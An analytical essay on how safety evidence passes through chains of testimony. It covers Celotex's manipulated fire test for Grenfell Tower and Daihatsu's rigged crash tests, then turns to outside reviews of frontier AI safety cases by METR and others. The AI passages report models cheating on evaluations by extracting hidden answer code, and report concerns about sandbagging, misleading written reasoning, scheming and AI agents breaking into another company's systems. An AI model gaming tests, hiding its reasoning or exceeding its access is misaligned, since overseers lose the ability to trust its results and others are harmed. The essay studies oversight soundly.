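The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The main fuel was the plastic core of the aluminium panels on the outside walls, but foam insulation behind the panels contributed. Most of that insulation was RS5000, made by the British company Celotex. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), a volume of the public inquiry's final report, reconstructs how Celotex came to sell RS5000 for tall buildings.

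Under official guidance, insulation on buildings over 18 metres high should barely burn, and RS5000 did not meet that standard. The alternative was to build a section of the complete wall, set fire to it in the BS 8414 test, and meet the criteria in BR 135. A pass applies only to the wall tested, so it doesn't show that the insulation is safe in a different wall.

Celotex paid for such a test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a testing laboratory near London, on 14 February 2014. The wall failed the test, which BRE stopped after 26 minutes when flames rose over the top of the rig.

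The wall passed its second test, on 2 May, after Celotex changed the design. Celotex thickened most of the outer panels from 8 to 12 millimetres and narrowed the gaps between them. It also added 6-millimetre boards of magnesium oxide, which doesn't burn, at the top of the rig and over a row of temperature sensors. The wall would have failed if the temperature there had gone above 600°C, and the boards made this less likely. Celotex covered the boards with 8-millimetre panels so that the surface stayed nearly level. These panels were ruby red and formed a visible band across the rig.

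BRE's test report listed the components of the wall but left out the magnesium oxide boards and the thinner red panels. Two photographs in the report could have revealed the omission. One showed the red bands before the test, and the other, taken as workers dismantled the rig, showed white boards in the same places. Celotex asked BRE to remove the second photograph and gave a false reason, but BRE kept it. Two BRE employees reviewed the report, and neither asked about the white boards.

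After that, each document told its readers less than the last:

| Document | What it revealed about the added boards | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Full test report, 32 pages, 1 August 2014 | A photograph, with nothing in the text | NHBC, as a final draft; Exova, the following March |
| Classification report, 12 pages, 4 August | Nothing, and it had no photographs | LABC |
| Celotex's abridged version, mid-August | Nothing, and it had no diagrams either | Celotex's customers, including Harley |
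| LABC certificate, 21 August | Nothing, and it didn't describe the tested wall | Harley, from Celotex |

LABC (Local Authority Building Control) represents the council departments that check building work. Its certificate said that RS5000 was acceptable on buildings over 18 metres high, provided the installer fixed it to something that doesn't burn. Celotex's product manager had emailed LABC this wording, and LABC copied it, including a typing error. Celotex was therefore the source of the claim in both its own brochure and LABC's certificate, though a buyer who saw both might have thought that two organisations agreed.

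LABC did make some checks. Its manager held back the certificate until the classification report arrived. Its assessor then noticed that the report covered only one wall, and asked whether the certificate should be limited to it. The manager agreed that the certificate should relate to what BRE had tested, but added that the construction was relatively standard, which he later accepted he had no basis for saying. LABC issued the broad certificate anyway. Four of its peer reviewers had earlier voted in favour without seeing a classification report.

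On 27 August, Celotex's salesman sent the abridged report and the certificate as assurances to Harley, the contractor that was going to fit the cladding on Grenfell Tower. This doesn't prove that Harley relied on them.

The testing company Exova relied on the full report to assess four other wall designs without testing them. It concluded that three would pass and that it couldn't judge the fourth, which had aluminium cladding, with certainty. Exova's staff could have been competent and still been misled, because they started from a wrong description of the tested wall.

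### Who knew about the boards?

BRE's test officer said he had not known about the magnesium oxide boards, but two Celotex employees said he had. The inquiry found other records that supported the Celotex employees. The officer had signed for a delivery of the red panels, and there was no sensible reason to have them except to cover the boards. His head-mounted camera had recorded him talking about "changing two things at the same time". Celotex had also emailed him to make sure that someone photographed that part of the rig, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were hiding the boards from him.

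Moore-Bick and colleagues concluded that the officer had known about the boards and had deliberately left them out of the report. He denied this, and the finding is an inquiry's, not a criminal court's. They found no sign that he had anything to gain personally. They thought that BRE had become too close to its customers and had put its finances ahead of its independence. NZ Herald quotes the inquiry's wider conclusion that BRE "was complicit" in Celotex's strategy. Asking what a speaker stands to gain may therefore not be enough. The officer could truthfully have answered "nothing", and a reviewer would have had to ask about BRE's income instead.

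The main failure in this chain was a dishonest omission by Celotex and, according to the inquiry's findings, by the BRE officer. The two reviewers inside BRE and the LABC voters failed by endorsing something they hadn't properly examined. The inquiry found no evidence that either BRE reviewer realised Celotex had manipulated the test.

BRE's procedures already required the test officer to compare the rig with the drawings, and the senior person who signed the report to check the photographs as well. Celotex had never commissioned drawings of the second rig, so a comparison would have revealed the changes at once. But if the officer knew about the boards, a form that he filled in alone would have been worthless. A colleague had to lay the two photographs side by side and ask what the white material was.

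An outsider could have asked Celotex how many times it had tested this wall and what it had changed after a failure. An honest answer would have led to the boards, but Celotex might not have given one. After a meeting with sceptical inspectors in June 2014, its staff wrote possible replies to awkward questions on a whiteboard, some of them not entirely frank. For example, if anyone asked why the panels were so thick, they could say that only 12-millimetre panels had been available.

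Asking somebody with less at stake would have been safer. The contractor who built the rig told the inquiry that nobody had instructed him to hide the boards, and he seems to have had no reason to keep quiet about them. In October 2014 the new product manager for RS5000 found out about the boards by asking a technical colleague how the test had worked, and he showed her on a diagram where they had been. She wrote "WTF?" on her copy of the report but didn't tell anyone that its description was wrong.

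One organisation, the National House Building Council (NHBC), refused to accept RS5000 on tall buildings. The NHBC, the largest private building-control body in England and Wales, had received the full report, including the photograph. It never learned about the boards or the failed test, but it doubted that anyone would build a wall like the one in the report. It reached a sound decision by asking whether the evidence was appropriate, even though it had missed that the evidence was untrue.

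NHBC had been much less careful with K15, a rival insulation from a company called Kingspan. For years it accepted K15 on tall buildings on the strength of a certificate and letters from Kingspan's technical department. One of its managers told the inquiry that a letter was enough even when NHBC knew nothing about the writer's knowledge or experience. (NHBC didn't inspect the work at Grenfell Tower.)

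Celotex reports that it commissioned another test in April 2018, of a wall built as closely as possible to the published description, and that this wall met the criteria. The added boards may have made no difference to the result in May 2014. But nobody had evidence for that when Celotex began selling RS5000, and a later pass doesn't make the earlier description accurate. Readers can also learn little from the 2014 and 2018 tests about Grenfell Tower, where the insulation was behind panels with a plastic core.

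### Crash tests at Daihatsu

At the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu, people falsified test results or the conditions of the tests. The company admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-collision tests. An independent committee then found 174 irregularities across 64 models, some as old as 1989, with more of them from 2014 onwards, Fortune (2023) reports. According to Jiji Press' *3 Daihatsu Models Lose Type Approval for Mass Production* (2024), Japan's transport ministry withdrew approval for three vehicles in January 2024 because somebody had altered the cars in the crash tests so that a timer set off the airbags. Such a test can show how well an airbag protects someone if it inflates at the right moment, but not whether the car would detect the crash.

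This failure was dishonesty at the start of the chain, where the tester vouches that the tested item is the same as the one on sale. Everyone further along could have read each report carefully and found nothing wrong. The ministry would have had the best chance of catching it by taking a car from the production line and repeating the crash, or at least by inspecting the test car's wiring beforehand. The committee blamed extreme pressure from tight schedules and managers who lacked expertise, among other things. Its summary added that if anyone at Daihatsu did cheat, "they would not be detected" (quoted in Manila Bulletin, *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests*, 2023).

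### Why such cases can't show how often chains break

All three cases became known because something had gone badly wrong. A collection of inquiries leaves out the safety cases that never led to trouble, so it can show how a chain breaks but not how often chains break. The wartime bomber count described earlier had the opposite bias, because it left out every plane that had been shot down.

Inquiries into disasters cannot show on their own how often advisers sign safety cases without reading them, or whether doing so raises the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that advisers sign 1,000 out of 10,000 safety cases without reading them. If 1% of the unread cases and 0.1% of the other 9,000 end in disaster, there will be 19 disasters, ten of them involving unread cases. Inquiries would then find an unread safety case behind 53% of the disasters, although only 10% of all safety cases went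 unread. They would find the same 53% if advisers failed to read 53% of all safety cases and this made no difference to the risk.

Knowing the outcome also makes the faulty link look more obvious than it was. Haddon-Cave could go straight to H73 because he knew what had burned. A reviewer in 2004 would have found H73 among the other hazards that BAE Systems had left open, with nothing to mark it as the one that would destroy an aircraft. The checks suggested here have the same bias, since it's easy to think of the right question when the answer has already been published. Counting open hazards or test runs is a more convincing check than most, because a reviewer could sensibly ask for the count without suspecting any particular fault.

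Inquiries also depend on testimony, which they don't always get. Three current or former employees of Arconic, which made the panels on Grenfell Tower, were in France and Germany and refused to give oral evidence, citing a French law that restricts sharing commercial information with foreign proceedings. Moore-Bick and colleagues thought the surviving documents still allowed them to reach clear conclusions, but they had many questions they could never put to the most important of the three.

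The Daihatsu case shows that a broken chain can also last for decades without causing a known accident. The oldest irregularity the committee found was 34 years old, and Daihatsu and its parent company, Toyota, said they knew of no accidents resulting from the falsified tests. Even this case doesn't show how often chains break, because 174 irregularities could be a large or small share of all the tests Daihatsu ran. To find that out, researchers would have to trace the evidence in a random sample of safety cases, most of them for products that have never hurt anyone.

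## How much of the evidence about frontier AI models rests on the developer's word?

Frontier AI models are the most capable of their time, and only a few companies build them. Some of these companies now publish structured arguments, much like safety cases, that a model is safe enough. The company has usually trained the model, run most of the tests and kept the records. Outside readers have to take its word for nearly all of this unless an independent party gets access.

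In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic published an argument of this kind for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the models acting on their own, against Anthropic's intentions, in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers what METR asked for, what it got and what it couldn't check.

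Some of the evidence came from METR, which had already measured how well both models handled software tasks, and anyone with access to the models could repeat some of Anthropic's tests. But only Anthropic could describe how the models had behaved inside the company, how they differed from earlier ones and which safeguards were running.

### What METR asked Anthropic to confirm

The review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft. Early on, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. Four of the assumptions were roughly these:

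- Nobody had trained or modified the model in a way that would quietly reduce the dangerous capabilities under assessment.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test at any stage of its training, and monitoring that should have detected this was running.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.
- Anthropic held no other information that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

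The last item is a direct question about omissions, which reviewers of test reports often fail to ask. Like most items on the list, it calls for a denial that no single employee can give from first-hand knowledge. The item about tests is better designed because it also covers whether anyone was looking.

METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. Anyone who knew an answer was wrong could then have objected, but a lack of objections means little if few people opened the document.

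The public can read METR's questions but not Anthropic's answers, which METR was unable to publish. METR had used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, a METR employee, says that METR removed some details of that checklist before publication, but that this did not change METR's conclusions.

### One interview and one corrected answer

After reading Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact the volunteers and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistency between the checklist and what that employee believed.

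The method was sound, but a single interview is a weak test. Suppose one answer was false, and one in five of the relevant employees knew it was false. One interview with a randomly chosen relevant employee would have had a 20% chance of exposing it, and ten would have had an 89% chance.

METR also asked for more detail on five subjects, including how much computation Anthropic had used to train its models. This mattered because part of Anthropic's argument was that experience with earlier models was a guide to Opus 4's behaviour if Opus 4 was not a huge step up from them. Anthropic supplied an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that also accounts for better algorithms, and later explained more of its method. METR could not directly verify the figures.

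Anthropic removed the estimate from the public report, and METR agreed that this was appropriate. So the public relies on METR, which relies on Anthropic, which relies on whichever employees made the estimate. Unlike the advisers who signed the Nimrod safety case, METR at least told its readers where its checking had stopped.

Another subject was the model's written reasoning, the text it produces as it works through a problem. Reviewers use this text as evidence of what the model is trying to do, but it may become less reliable if training rewards or penalises the model for what it writes there.

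Anthropic first indicated on the checklist that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic has attributed the mistake to internal miscommunication.

This resembles an honest error in the middle of a testimony chain. Someone answered for the company without being in a position to know, and METR couldn't tell this from the first answer. The correction was important because METR's main disagreement with the report was about how much anyone could infer from an absence of suspicious reasoning.

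It is encouraging that Anthropic looked again and reported a result that weakened its own case. But METR asked for more detail on only five subjects, and it is a little worrying that nobody outside the company knows whether an equally close look at the other answers would have changed any of them.

METR still agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Most of that drop probably reflects real improvements to Anthropic's report, but readers of the published version can't see what the earlier issues were.

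### Evidence that arrived after release

METR changed this practice in 2026. Anthropic sent it two versions of a sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. In March, METR published a review of each and recommended that readers use its review of the original version, which let them see what the company had claimed before anyone challenged it.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR was as confident as it was partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

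In May, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey in which Anthropic's staff described their use of the model. METR found that the survey provided little information about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people answer similar surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

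The sample size matters. If 15 randomly chosen employees all say that the model can't do their jobs, a reader can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 18% of the whole staff would say it can. If the staff tend to misjudge the model in the same direction, a larger sample won't correct that error.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

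In both reviews, public experience made up for weaknesses in the developer's evidence. That experience doesn't depend on the developer's word, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model, and "no public reports" has the same weakness as the hospital log's "no incidents were found".

### Four companies and a way out

METR next tried assessing companies instead of single models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They also supplied a wide range of non-public information, partly by answering a questionnaire. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked each to approve the release of its own non-public information, and then wrote a public report that no company could veto.

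METR also let participants withdraw silently before they approved the release of their information. A reader who sees four names can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its private report. The same doubt applied to the pump laboratory's 400 passes.

The companies could remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this explicitly only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, because few reviewers report what they leave out.

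In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a problem much like the pump analyst's. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR had to decide how to count those attempts:

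| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours |
| Discard those attempts | About 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR published all three results and considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The outside evaluation therefore depended partly on the developer's word. Signed results from secure hardware could have confirmed those scores, but they could not have shown that OpenAI had shared the unfavourable ones too.

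OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could detect serious problems. Reports that go against the company's interest deserve extra weight, but METR didn't say how it could have known whether OpenAI had passed on every relevant incident.

### What lay behind two labels in DeepMind's safety case

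METR gained access to private information by accepting limits on what it could publish. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) instead relied almost entirely on public documents. They reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend.

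Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped to develop, so their favourable opinion of the method isn't independent.

To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then worked out for itself how the model might cause severe harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, searched every step for defeaters, and then criticised each other's work. Finally, the team built three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case is not good enough.

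DeepMind argues first that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and the situation it is in. Its second claim is that tests showed the model lacked at least one of them. Barrett and colleagues found that two pieces of evidence for the first claim were much weaker than their labels suggested.

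DeepMind labelled the evidence that situational awareness is necessary "expert consensus" and cited two sources for this. The reviewers judged that these supported at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind also cited other sources to describe a disagreement about how much awareness a model would need, and of what kind, which casts some doubt on the claim of consensus.

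The other label, "threat modelling and examples", supported the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no formal threat model, worked examples, case studies or data behind the label. The closest thing was a short paragraph, which they called an intuitive analogy, stating that oversight of employees had historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company.

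Both labels described a kind of work, and a reader would assume that somebody had done it. Anyone who asked "who agreed?" or "which examples?" would have found the two citations or the short paragraph in an afternoon.

The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the premise about ordinary oversight. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These incidents are good evidence that ordinary controls can fail badly. However, the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or a large number of casualties, and their figure for Knight Capital is less than half that amount. Both incidents were also accidents, so they are weaker evidence about whether oversight stops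 deliberate sabotage.

DeepMind published its tests, and anyone with access to the model can repeat them, so this part of the case depends less on DeepMind's word. Barrett and colleagues thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which may be harsh on a research paper. They also couldn't tell whether supporting documents, such as a hazard analysis, were confidential or didn't exist. They recommend that developers who withhold evidence at least state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

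### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider can replace the developer's word on a single question by running a test inside the company. In 2025, METR had to ask Anthropic for evidence that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was accurate. In 2026, according to METR's list of publications, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of that monitoring directly. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies.

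Embedded evaluators go further. These outside reviewers work inside a company with access much like its own staff's. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit them. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with the outside evaluator METR in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers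 employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

In 2025 METR asked how much pressure training had put on the model's reasoning, and the first answer it received was wrong. Embedding an evaluator with the developer should shorten the chain of reports considerably, because the evaluator may be able to look at the training records or speak directly to the person who ran the training. The compute estimates could be harder to check, because it isn't clear that anyone could redo them without knowing the model's architecture.

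OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It describes their work as complementing OpenAI's own safety cases. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

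Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess, among other things, whether any model has tried to undermine its own safeguards during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

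The main arrangements replace different parts of the chain:

| Arrangement | What the outsiders can observe | What they may still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, and staff in their daily work | Facts that depend on the architecture or on customer data |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of the model, test records and monitoring records from its largest reinforcement-learning run | Whether other training runs were similar |
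| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and behaviour that monitoring has flagged | Whether the selection left out anything important |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's alignment tests | How the models behave outside those tests |

Access to people is the main point of dispute. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

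Apollo also can't publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable, since one employee may be mistaken and the company would be accountable for its reply. But it can make a witness's first-hand account depend on the company's word. Suppose an engineer says she saw 15 incidents and the official count is 12. If no other record exists and OpenAI refuses to attest to her number, Apollo can't report what she said, though Mowshowitz's extract makes clear that it can report the refusal.

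Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to the whole arrangement, partly because OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it has an interest too.) The article also describes a weakness that better terms wouldn't remove. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and had six days on site. They had so much material to examine that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Readers of such a report rely on investigators who rely partly on software whose work they can't fully check.

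METR had tentatively planned a second round of its four-company assessment for late 2026. As of 5 November, its list of publications included no report from that round, but it did include reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

### How far to rely on the developer

Developers have good reasons for not publishing everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computation and training, is commercially sensitive. METR agreed with the redactions to Anthropic's 2025 report after reading the full text, so Anthropic was not just using confidentiality as an excuse in that case.

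The staff also know things that an outsider would need months to learn. METR asked the question that exposed the wrong answer about training pressure, but Anthropic had to investigate. Direct observation also takes a lot of time. Barrett's team spent four person-months on one published safety case without seeing any internal records, and six Apollo employees working full time for four months would spend 24 person-months. If reviewers tried to observe everything themselves, a company could release its next model before they finished.

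The main reason for caution is that the developer wants to release the model and also controls most of the evidence about it. Contracts can extend that control to outside reviewers. For example, OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on OpenAI's non-public information. METR said it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review, which it understood to be about confidentiality, but it still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The developer also chooses which reviewers get access, so a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism.

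It seems reasonable to take the developer's word on routine matters, such as which version of a model it supplied, especially where a reviewer could easily catch a false answer. Direct observation is worth the effort when the conclusion depends on a claim that something never happened. In 2025 METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers, so that Anthropic's claims to have found no concerning incidents would be more convincing. An embedded evaluator who can search the records has a much better chance of testing such a claim than one who sends a questionnaire.

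So far this access depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners, whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but METR is not backed by a regulator. Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies also promised independent assessments in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026.

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose records it would rather keep private. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The count of 80 is an allegation, and the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to produce the records behind it. But by then the incidents are long past, and any decision that relied on an incomplete count has already been made.
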